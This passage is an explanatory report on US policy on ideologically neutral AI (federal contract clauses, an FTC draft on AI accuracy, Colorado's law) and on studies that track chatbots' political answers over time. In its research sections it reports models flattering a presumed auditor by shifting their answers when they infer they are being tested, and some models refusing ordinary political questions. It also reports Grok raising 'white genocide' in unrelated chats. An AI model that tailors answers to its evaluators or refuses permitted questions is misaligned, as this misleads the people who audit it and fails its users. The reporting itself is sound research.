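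| Subject | Vought's memo | The department's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Developers must not intentionally build in ideological judgments | Default answers must not systematically favor or disfavor any party, ideology or viewpoint |
| Exceptions | Judgments that the user prompts or can readily see | An explicit request for a particular perspective |
| Bias tests | Agencies may ask for results | Contractors must run them and share summaries on request |
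| Changes to the model | Agencies should consider asking for updated disclosures | Contractors must give advance written notice of material changes |
| Violations | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct them | A period to fix the problem, then withheld payment, suspended functions or termination |

The most important change is to the definition of neutrality. A model that leans left by accident satisfies Vought's rule, which concerns intent, but could violate the department's. The new wording also creates a problem for factual answers, since an accurate answer about vaccines and autism disadvantages one viewpoint. The department presumably expects contractors to resolve such cases through the truth-seeking principle, but a contractor worried about payment might make its model answer vaguely instead.

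The department can ask for system prompts and safety policies that materially affect a model's behavior. Contractors must also give notice before changing safety policies or moderation settings in ways likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. If OpenAI sold ChatGPT under this clause and planned to rewrite its rules on political opinions, the department might learn of the change before the public did.

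Some of the older language about discrimination survived. The department's clause includes the heading "Ideological Neutrality and Non-Discrimination" and requires tests for both demographic and ideological bias. Officials must also assess a model's implications for civil rights before buying it. Much of this resembles policy under Biden, which suggests that Trump's order added a new meaning of bias to federal purchasing without fully replacing the old one.

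The clause excludes contracts for managing and operating the department's facilities, including most of its national laboratories, because officials had not worked out how to apply the policy to research. It does apply to subcontractors, so a small firm that builds a help desk on another company's model would have to meet the same terms.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, on state AI laws, on the same day that Vought issued his memo. In it, he gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, 90 days to explain how its ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models and when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

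The FTC published a draft on 1 July 2026, almost four months late. The draft concerns models sold to anyone, unlike the purchasing rules. In his July 2025 order, Trump had expressed reluctance to regulate how AI models work "in the private marketplace".

The legal argument has four steps:

1. AI companies advertise their models as accurate. The FTC quoted Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion".
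2. Consumers believe these claims. The FTC cited a figure that more than 90 percent of users don't check a model's answers any further.
3. A company secretly trains its model to put some other goal ahead of accuracy.
4. The gap between what the company promised and what it built is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them, so it is deceptive whatever the company's motive.

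PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) describes the main example in the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, in which a developer trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts. The proposal mostly doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* reports that the FTC distinguished intentional steering from hallucinations, which are false statements that a model produces because of its technical limits.

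OpenAI tells its models to report average SAT scores by ethnicity when asked. If a rival advertised perfect accuracy while secretly training its model to change those scores, most people would say it had deceived its customers. Few disputes would be so clear. A company might train its model to add context about school funding, or to answer cautiously because users had misused similar figures. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) predicted that companies would complain about undefined terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives". The FTC conceded that the line "may be difficult to draw".

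### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 to stop what it called algorithmic discrimination. In his December order, Trump accused the law of requiring companies to "embed ideological bias within models". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the law didn't expressly require that. It did require measures against discrimination. Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. In May the legislature replaced the law before most of the dispute was resolved.

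The FTC made Colorado its main example, although the state had already replaced the disputed rules when Sequeira (2026) reported on the proposal in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" the rules, but it argued that the new version raised many of the same concerns. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

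According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC describes Colorado's act as requiring companies to "avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts" (uneven results for different groups). For example, a developer might adjust a model that scores loan applicants because it rejected one ethnic group more often than others. If the developer advertised the scores as accurate without disclosing the adjustment, the FTC would call that deceptive and would not accept Colorado's law as an excuse.

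Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) dispute this account of the law. They say the new version covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and lending. It requires documentation and notices to consumers, and it divides liability for discrimination that state law already prohibited. On this reading, it has very little to do with how a general chatbot discusses politics. Their argument seems stronger, because telling an applicant that software helped to reject her gives her more accurate information.

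The FTC's theory isn't limited to Colorado. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports the agency's view that training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses may break federal law. In 2023, several companies promised the Biden administration that they would reduce discrimination. A company that kept that promise without disclosing how it changed its chatbot could now face a complaint.

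### Disclosure as a defense

A company could defend itself by making clear to users that it gives priority to something other than accuracy, according to the FTC summary in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The FTC would not accept a notice hidden in the terms of service. The further a model departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be.

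A published model spec might be a weaker defense against the FTC than a company hopes. Few people who ask ChatGPT about rent control have read OpenAI's Model Spec, so the FTC could treat it much like fine print. Trump's purchasing order, by contrast, lets vendors be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt. The same document might therefore satisfy a federal buyer but not the FTC.

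The rule could also discourage detailed specs, because investigators could compare a company's published reasons for each political instruction with its advertising. The FTC would first have to uncover the reasons of a company that published nothing, even though that company would be concealing more.

### The First Amendment objections

CyberScoop reported that critics from across the political spectrum opposed the draft. They mainly argued that the FTC cannot decide whether a model is biased without judging what the model says, and that the First Amendment leaves this judgment to speakers and their audiences.

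Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF relied heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about state laws on social media moderation. The Court wrote that it is "no job for government" to decide the right balance of private expression. The groups compare training an AI model to the editorial choices in that case. Developers select data, reward some answers over others and write instructions, so no unaltered, neutral model exists for the FTC to restore. The comparison is plausible but not settled, because the Court was discussing platforms that arrange other people's posts, while a chatbot writes its own answers.

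*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) focuses on the FTC's own history. In 2004 the FTC received a petition to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced". The Republican chairman, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw no way to assess the slogan without assessing the news. The paper also points out that encyclopedias had long promised accuracy and impartiality. It accepts that the FTC can act against false claims that are easy to check, citing a case about a publisher that advertised a book as a way to prevent most diseases, but "truth-seeking" is much harder to disprove.

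The ACLU (2026) objected that companies could face liability for trying to obey state laws against discrimination. The Cato Institute argued that the FTC could punish any company whose view of the truth differed from the agency's, including one that made a mistake. The claim about mistakes is overstated, since the draft largely excludes honest errors.

The objection about viewpoint is harder to answer. The draft's examples of improper goals include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", both goals of the left. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF warn that a later commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines. They also doubt that this administration can judge whether a model is accurate, because the White House still maintains that the 2020 election, which Biden won, was "rigged and stolen".

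Critics sometimes understate the strength of the FTC's case. The agency has already acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI products could do, including one that advertised a chatbot as a replacement for a lawyer. It also says companies may pursue other goals as long as they disclose them, and in FTC (2026) its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, invited businesses and consumers to describe their experiences. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) calls the integrity of chatbots a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for medical and financial advice.

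Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that ordinary deception law may apply if a company explicitly advertises one thing and secretly builds another. They disagree with the FTC about implied promises. The FTC infers from general advertising that users expect every answer to be free of undisclosed ideology, but the groups found no survey or complaint data to support that claim. They also noted that "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises, so consumers might reasonably expect Grok and Claude to behave differently.

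The attempt to override state law is the weakest part of the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) draft policy statement. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law and creates no new duties. In 2010, a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission could not enforce its own internet policy statement against Comcast without authority from Congress. The FTC would probably face the same objection.

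The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) set 31 July as the deadline for comments. The agency does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December.

### Pressure without a binding order

The draft could influence companies even if the FTC never finishes it. An investigation is expensive, and a company can avoid the risk of one by changing a few instructions in advance. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF call this jawboning, because the agency can use a vague threat to get what it might fail to win in court.

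American law allows officials to criticize and persuade, but not to coerce a company into suppressing speech. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent booksellers notices about objectionable books, even though the notices had no legal force. It reaffirmed the rule against coercion in a 2024 case brought by the National Rifle Association. But in another 2024 case, about the Biden administration's contacts with social media companies, it ruled that the plaintiffs couldn't sue because they hadn't shown enough connection between the officials' actions and their own injuries. A user who sued over the belief that the White House made ChatGPT more conservative would face a similar problem.

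The three groups also argue that the administration applies its principles unequally. It took no action against xAI after updates made Grok bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations or praise Musk extravagantly, yet it tried to cut Anthropic off from the government. The failure to investigate Grok is good evidence that the administration's concern about steering is selective. The treatment of Anthropic is weaker evidence because the company's dispute with the Pentagon was largely about contract terms.

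Another of their examples has a problem with dates. They suggest that a 2025 FTC inquiry into social media "censorship" helped persuade Meta to relax its moderation rules. But Meta announced its best-known relaxation on 7 January 2025, before Trump took office and about six weeks before the inquiry opened. If they mean that change, Meta was anticipating the new government and cannot have been reacting to the inquiry.

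Congress has put pressure on AI companies while investigating whether the Biden administration had pressured them. On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple, but not xAI. He asked for records of any attempt by the administration to make them censor lawful speech in their AI products.

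Jordan's question was legitimate, since officials of either party can pressure a company in private. But his letters also warned companies that the new majority might treat their earlier work on bias as censorship. Anthropic had already removed the Biden commitments from its website, so the letters don't explain that decision. The later version of Apple's leaked rater guidelines dates from March 2025, the same month as the letters, so it is unknown which came first. From January 2027, Democratic committee chairs will be able to ask the same companies about their contacts with Trump's officials.

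In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that chatbots had ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might be deceptive under state consumer law. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly refused to produce a ranking at all. The FTC made a similar argument a year later, but Bailey applied his to an opinion about a sitting president.

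The easiest way for a company to respond to that kind of letter is to tell its model not to rank presidents. In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction, in one of its examples, not to choose between the current and former presidents. Other companies could make the same change in a system prompt without announcing it.

### What binds whom

| Text | Who has to comply | Risk for an AI company that ignores it |
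|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, 2023 | Nobody, though companies made public promises | Criticism, and possibly a deception claim over a broken promise |
| Executive Order 14110, 2023–2025 | Agencies, plus some reporting by developers of the largest models | None since the revocation |
| Executive Order 14319 and M-26-04 | Agencies, and sellers through their contracts | Lost federal sales |
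| Energy Department clause | Its contractors and subcontractors | Withheld payment or termination |
| Executive Order 14365 | Federal agencies | None directly |
| FTC draft | Nobody | An investigation under the existing ban on deception, which binds almost every company |
| Letters from Jordan and Bailey | Nobody, unless a subpoena or formal demand follows | Bad publicity and a larger inquiry |

How much a company stands to lose depends only loosely on the text's legal force. A developer with no federal customers can ignore the Energy Department's binding clause, while a developer with a billion users may take the nonbinding FTC draft very seriously.

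OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple did not cite the July 2025 order, M-26-04 or the FTC draft in the reasons they gave for the rule changes described so far. Anthropic came closest in August 2025, when it referred to "regulatory developments", which could mean almost any law in any country. Anthropic has linked some of its safety practices to voluntary commitments by name, but those practices are separate from its rules on political answers.

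A company has good reasons not to cite these documents. If Anthropic announced that it had changed Claude to comply with an order against "woke AI", customers on the left might object, and conservatives might ask what had been wrong with Claude before. The company may instead explain the change to a contracting officer. The Energy Department's clause requires a vendor to give notice of important changes to its safety policies, but not to tell the public.

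## Repeated measurements of the political answers of models

Researchers who have repeatedly asked chatbots the same political questions over weeks or years have found mostly small changes in the answers, some of them sudden. None of these researchers has traced a change in answers to a dated rule change that followed an election. Their work does show how much answers vary when no published rule has changed, and the effect of a new rule would have to stand out from that variation.

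### How researchers measure drift

Drift is a change over time in the answers that a product gives, under the same name, to the same questions. Researchers measure it by asking a fixed list of questions at regular intervals. They have to start before the event they want to study because, as Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, nobody can find out what a chatbot would have answered last year.

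A chatbot may answer the same question differently a minute later, so one answer per day isn't enough. Researchers repeat each question and treat the differences between those answers as random variation. They also need to start a new chat each time, because many chatbots now remember earlier conversations.

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, gives a formula for drift. Chatbots in this study scored the long-term effect of presidential actions from −5 to +5, twice a day. For one chatbot and one action, the drift over d days is:

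drift(d) = 1 / (4 × N) × Σ |v(t + d, i) − v(t, j)|

Here v(t, j) is the score on day t in run j, and N is the number of pairs of days d days apart. The sum covers all those pairs and, for each pair, the four ways of matching one of the two runs on one day with one of the two runs on the other. The result is the average gap between two scores given d days apart. When d is zero, the formula compares only the two runs of the same day, which gives the random variation.

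Suppose an invented chatbot scores a tax cut on three days:

| Day | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 3 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 2 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 1 |

The gaps within each day are 1, 0 and 1, so the random variation is their average, 0.67. The four gaps between Monday and Tuesday add up to 2, and the four between Tuesday and Wednesday add up to 6, so the drift over one day is 8 divided by 8, or 1.0. The four gaps between Monday and Wednesday add up to 8, so the drift over two days is 8 divided by 4, or 2.0. If chance alone had caused the gaps, all three figures would have been about the same.

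The formula does not account for the direction of a change. A chatbot whose scores rose by two points would have the same drift as one whose scores fell by two, so a researcher looking for a shift to the left or right also has to check which way the scores moved.

### The 2024 election season

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind and the source of the MIT findings on Biden, Harris and Trump discussed earlier. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front, producing more than 12,000 prompts. They sent most of these to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. The study cost them about $33,000, on top of free credits from OpenAI and Google.

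Some of the questions, such as one about a candidate's voting record before 2024, should have had the same answer all season, while the answers to others, such as who would win, could change with the news. Eight of the models had no internet access, so campaign news couldn't affect their answers unless their developers updated them.

Because free-text answers are hard to compare directly, the researchers used a program to turn each one into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each answer was from the model's average answer to that question. A lasting change shows up as a step in the graph of these distances.

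The researchers found three clear steps, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and could explain only the last, when OpenAI switched the name "GPT-4o" from a May version of the model to an August version. The 3 September step affected several Claude and GPT models but not Gemini 1.0 Pro. It is hard to see why two competing companies would have changed several models on the same day. The Perplexity model in the study also switched to a different version that day, so the researchers may have edited their own querying software then, although they don't suggest this.

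The changes in wording were mild. On 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended a forecast of Harris's popularity by mentioning a "net unfavorable rating". A day later, it mentioned "the challenges she faces in public perception" instead. The step on 3 September was prominent in predictions and exit-poll questions but didn't appear in answers about how the election works.

The models' answers also contained a lot of unexplained noise. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied from day to day much more than Claude 3 Haiku's, even though the researchers had set the models' randomness to zero. Another apparent change, in a version of GPT-4o with web search, probably came from the study's limit on answer length, which cut off more answers from mid-October.

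Changes inside the companies' systems or in the study's setup explain the steps better than the campaign does. A developer could still have adjusted its safeguards because of something in the campaign, a possibility Cen and colleagues leave open. Their comparison of answers before and after Harris's nomination can't show whether this happened. The "before" period lasted only two weeks, and all three steps fell in the "after" period, so a model update could have caused some of the differences.

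The study ended a week after the election and about ten weeks before the inauguration, so it contains no answers given under the new government.

### Judgments of presidents before the 2026 midterms

Vasilyev tested chatbots through their consumer websites, as an ordinary user would, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. The five configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. Each judged 40 actions by the Obama, Biden and both Trump administrations, along with 15 hypothetical reforms.

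| Scores compared, for presidential actions | Average gap | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27–0.39 | Mistral, 0.55 |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62 | Mistral, about 1.0 |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67–0.88 | The two Opus settings, 0.38 |

Switching to another company's chatbot thus usually changed a score more than waiting 25 days did. Even the growth in the second row overstates the drift. The gap jumped by 0.08 to 0.20 points after a single day, probably because the actions were listed in a new order each day. From then until day 25, it grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral's chatbot.

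Mistral's chatbot changed abruptly on 27 September, when the company moved the account to a new version of its service. Its comments became about three times as long, its stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale, and the average size of its scores for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50. The main visible sign of the move was that "incognito" mode had become "Temporary chat". The move explains these changes well, and nothing connects them with the midterms.

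Opus 5's answers also changed, but only temporarily. On five days between 15 and 21 September, it gave more scores of zero and used words such as "uncertain" about twice as often. This ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The cause is unknown, but Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change, as its only version is dated 24 July.

In this episode, Opus became more cautious rather than more conservative. All five configurations gave the Obama and Biden actions positive average scores (+2.65 and +2.04 across the configurations) and the actions of both Trump terms negative ones (−0.67 and −2.95). When Opus's scores moved toward zero, its scores for Trump's actions therefore rose, while those for Obama's and Biden's fell. Someone who had asked only about Trump would have reported a shift to the right seven weeks before an election.

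The study has some weaknesses as a measure of politics. Opus 5 helped choose the actions that it and the other models then judged, and Vasilyev didn't test whether naming the administration affected the scores. The measurements also stopped three weeks before the vote, too early to pick up any reaction to the Democratic victory.

### From one GPT version to the next

In early 2025 several news outlets reported that ChatGPT was moving to the right. Their source was *"Turning right?"*, a paper for which Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu collected 3,000 responses from each GPT model to the Political Compass Test (Hedrih, 2025, *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*). This quiz has 62 statements and places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. All the models landed in the libertarian-left quarter, but the newer ones were further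 to the right.

The headlines appeared just after Trump took office, but the models were much older. According to ZME Science, the comparison included GPT-3.5 versions 0613 and 1106, which date from June and November 2023. The shift therefore happened about a year before the 2024 election and can't have been a response to its result.

The cause of the shifts is less clear. Euronews (2025) reported that the researchers suggested changes in training data, interactions with users, or updates to the chatbot. But the researchers also wrote that the shifts were not directly linked to changes in training datasets. Statistical significance also doesn't mean much here, because with thousands of responses, even a shift too small for users to notice can be significant.

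In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) compared a longer series of models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used dated versions, so that a model couldn't change during the test, and asked each question in several wordings. Across 4,000 answers, newer models appeared less left-leaning but still produced progressive personality profiles. RC Trust (2026), the research center behind the project, says more cautiously that "some newer versions" were somewhat less aligned with certain positions.

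An earlier comparison of two of these models used the Political Compass, where each axis runs from −10 to +10. GPT-3.5 scored −6.59 on economics and −6.07 on social questions, while GPT-4 scored −5.40 and −4.73. GPT-4 was a little over one point closer to the center on each axis but still well to the left.

Only GPT-5.2 came out after Trump returned to office. The gap between it and GPT-4o could reflect the February 2025 Model Spec, but OpenAI also changed its training data and methods and the size and design of its models in that period. Comparing two versions can't separate these causes.

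For *Changing Tunes* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 questions about regulatory changes every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed generally neutral but shifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new model. They also became less certain over time.

Those last two findings may reflect the same change. If a model that starts somewhat left of center hedges more, its average answer moves right, toward the center. This happened in the Opus 5 episode. To tell caution from conservatism, researchers would have to look at the questions on which a model had started right of center. A more cautious model would move left on those, while a more conservative one would stay put or move further right.

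### Before and after Trump's return

The Brookings study comes closest to testing whether the change of government affected chatbots' answers. In the fall of 2025, its researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, then compared the results with those David Rozado published in 2024. They used Rozado's exact wording and asked each question three times.

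The researchers found no evidence that the mainstream chatbots, except Grok, had become meaningfully more conservative. This is good evidence against a large shift across the industry but weaker evidence against a small one, because they collected only three answers per question and kept only the most common one. A model that had gone from agreeing with a statement every time to agreeing two times out of three would have received the same score.

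Refusals also limit the comparison. Gemini refused to answer throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 usually answered, but its successor, Sonnet 4.5, refused much more often, and some of its answers included a statement that the choice was arbitrary. Brookings suspected that Anthropic had added safeguards. Claude's political behavior thus changed within the new president's first year, but the change didn't register as a move to the left or right.

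Grok moved right on the Political Compass. The New York Times also found that Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions shifted to the right between its May and July 2025 versions. Musk's own politics and his habit of having Grok's instructions edited after it gave answers he disliked explain the shift better than pressure from the administration, because Musk had publicly fallen out with Trump in the meantime.

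Refusals are easier to track than opinions because a researcher doesn't need to decide where the political center is. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that regularly asks models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. In the summer of 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would.

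The system also detected changes that nobody had announced. GPT-4.1 refused more text about Israel in August 2025, during the war in Gaza. In early September, while Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more text about the subject. Its refusals returned to normal a week later.

These coincidences are suggestive, but some would occur by chance. The researchers grouped their topics into 52 categories. If each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a round of testing, a typical round would produce two or three per model. Abortion and Israel are in the news so often that a false alarm on either would probably fall close to some event. Metaxa and Engler, one of whom helped build the system, accept that such data can't prove a link to company policy.

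### Newer and larger models that lean left

Other research has found a left lean that persists or grows. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave open models the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German quiz that matches voters with parties. They converted each model's agreement with the parties into hypothetical seats in the German parliament. They scored the result from zero, for a centered parliament, to 100 percent, for one in which the party furthest to one side holds every seat.

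All the models came out left of center, and larger ones further left:

- **7 and 8 billion parameters:** 9 percent on average.
- **32 billion:** 14 percent.
- **The largest models:** 22 percent.

Newer Llama 3 models also scored 3 percentage points further left than Llama 2 models with about as many parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. That difference comes from only two pairs of models and 38 statements, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect of size has more support, because *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, which tested seven open models in 14 languages, also found that larger models were more libertarian-left.

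The lean appears in several other kinds of test:

- *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models with parties' real votes in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, and found consistent center-left tendencies.
- *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play over several turns instead of a questionnaire. Seven of its eight models leaned left, and Grok leaned right.
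- Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models, tried 2,500 political statements on leading models in 2025. All of them scored left of center, with Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral, according to *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026).

These findings are compatible with the rightward drift in GPT models, because a model can move a point toward the center and still be on the left, as GPT-4 did. But if increasing a model's size pushes its answers to the left, a company that trains larger models each year would have to correct more each year to keep the same political lean. Measurements could then show no change even though the company had made a considerable effort to change the answers.

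### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a political test in the fall of 2025, within a few months of the executive order on ideological neutrality. Neither test places a model on a left-right scale.

OpenAI used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, each topic worded in five ways that ranged from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. Another AI model graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

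- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political feelings
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to discuss a political topic without good reason

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less political bias than its earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of it. The improvement fits the February 2025 Model Spec, which discourages the faults the test measured. But OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, and a company is likely to do well on a test of its own priorities. Brookings also objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the work.

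Anthropic tests models with paired prompts from opposite political sides, like those that Vought's memo later suggested to agencies. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. A Claude model graded how similar the two answers were in depth and quality, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model refused to answer.

| Model | Even-handedness, November 2025 |
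|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The gaps between the top four are too small to mean much. The scores also depend on the grader. When Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader instead of Claude, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gave more weight than GPT-5 to whether both answers had comparable substance and presentation. Llama 4's low score may therefore partly reflect Claude's grading standards.

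Anthropic released its test publicly, so outsiders can repeat it on later models. The company says it has reported on political bias for every model since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025. That series begins a month after the inauguration, so it doesn't show Claude's political bias before then. Anthropic's 2026 test of election requests can't extend the series because it measured something different.

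### Why different tests give different leans

The results for Grok show how much depends on the test:

| Test | Result for Grok |
|---|---|
| Political Compass, 2025 | Clearly further right than in 2024 |
| Pew quiz, 2025 | "Establishment liberal" |
| Anthropic's paired requests, 2025 | 96 percent even-handed |
| *PoliticsBench*, 2026 | Leans right |

The tests did not all use the same version of Grok, but the first two, which Brookings ran in the same study, still gave opposite impressions.

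One reason is that the tests measure different things. A quiz records which answer the model chooses, while Anthropic's test measures whether it helps both sides equally well. A model could favor higher taxes every time it was forced to choose and still write equally good essays for and against them, so it would score as left-leaning on the quiz and perfectly even-handed on Anthropic's test.

Forcing models to pick an answer from a list is a problem because people rarely use chatbots this way, as Rozado (2025) notes in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, although his own earlier work relied on such quizzes. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) attributes some of the conflicting results in this field to differences in prompting. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) took refusals into account and found that models often avoided taking a position.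 Sonnet 4.5 refused many of the quiz questions at Brookings but rarely refused the essay requests in Anthropic's test, so its willingness to discuss politics also depended on the format.

Models also adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses by giving six leading models three standard political tests and changing only what the user said about themselves. When the user gave no identity, the models inferred that the questioner was a researcher or an auditor. When asked which answer that person would expect, they picked the Democratic-leaning option 75 percent of the time, almost as often as when the user claimed to be progressive.

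Part of the left lean in published studies may therefore be a response to being tested. If a new model flatters its users less, its quiz answers could move to the right even if the company hasn't changed the model's political rules. OpenAI worked to reduce flattery after the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, which could have affected comparisons of its models from before and after that year.

Exler and colleagues place models relative to the parties that hold seats in parliament, and they acknowledge that a change in the political landscape can alter the score of a model that hasn't changed. An election can do this by removing a party from parliament. Scores also varied by language, with their models averaging 13.5 percent in German and 15.0 percent in English.

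Researchers can also measure bias by asking people whether they see it in models' answers. In a Stanford study reported by Harrison (2025), both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in answers on contentious topics. This method avoids the problems of quizzes, but the public's idea of bias may itself change after an election. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025).

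### Why no study has tied a shift to a rule

OpenAI's Model Spec of 12 February 2025 is the obvious version to study, because its date is exact and it clearly changed the passages on politics. A convincing study would have required asking ChatGPT the same questions every week from the fall of 2024 until the summer of 2025. Cen and colleagues stopped measuring in November 2024, and AI Watchman's published results cover the summer of 2025. The Brookings researchers had measurements from before and after 12 February, but none close to that date.

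Well-timed measurements alone would not show whether new rules changed the answers. OpenAI's models can lag behind the Spec, so there is no single day on which the answers should change. New rules also tend to arrive with a new model, along with new training data and many other changes. The rules are therefore only one possible cause of the shifts that *Changing Tunes* finds at the time of new releases.

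Comparison with other companies' models would help show how much of a shift is due to a rule change. Suppose ChatGPT's answers had moved four points to the right between January and June 2025, while those of three rivals with unchanged published rules had moved three points. Only the remaining point could plausibly be due to the new Spec. Even this would be uncertain, since the rivals faced the same administration and may have changed their unpublished rater guidelines.

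The effect of a rule may also be too small to detect. Most of the chatbots in Vasilyev's study drifted by about a tenth of a point in 25 days on an 11-point scale, and unexplained changes in the service moved some of them much more. These changes could easily hide the effect of a rule that made a model slightly more willing to present conservative arguments.

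## Tests of whether changing the text changes the model

A new rule about politics affects users only if the model follows it. Repeated measurements rarely isolate the effect of a rule, but in an experiment researchers can change only the training examples or only the system prompt and then compare the answers. The results suggest that a company can change a model's political answers fairly easily, but that matching them to a particular text is much harder.

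### Which stage of training sets political stances

Developers turn a model that predicts text into an assistant through post-training, which usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which a rater or another model has marked one as better. Rater guidelines mainly affect the second stage. A model spec can affect both, because staff can use it to write the sample answers and to decide which answer in a pair is better.

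To find out which stage matters more, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through post-training in *Value Drifts*. They saved copies along the way and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each copy answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 percent.

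The average of these estimates gives v, the probability that a model takes stance s on topic T. The drift between an earlier copy t and a later copy t′ is:

drift(s, T) = v(t′, s, T) − v(t, s, T)

For example, if the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift is +0.38. The probabilities of the three stances add up to 1, so the drifts for supportive and opposing answers must add up to −0.38. The researchers also measured drift time, the share of a training stage that passes before a stance's probability comes close to its highest or lowest point.

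Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the effect depended on the sample answers. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, made the smaller Llama model much more neutral on immigration (+0.38). Its neutrality was close to its peak after only 9 percent of the training. Training on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks and answers, barely increased the same model's neutrality (+0.01) but made it more supportive (+0.15).

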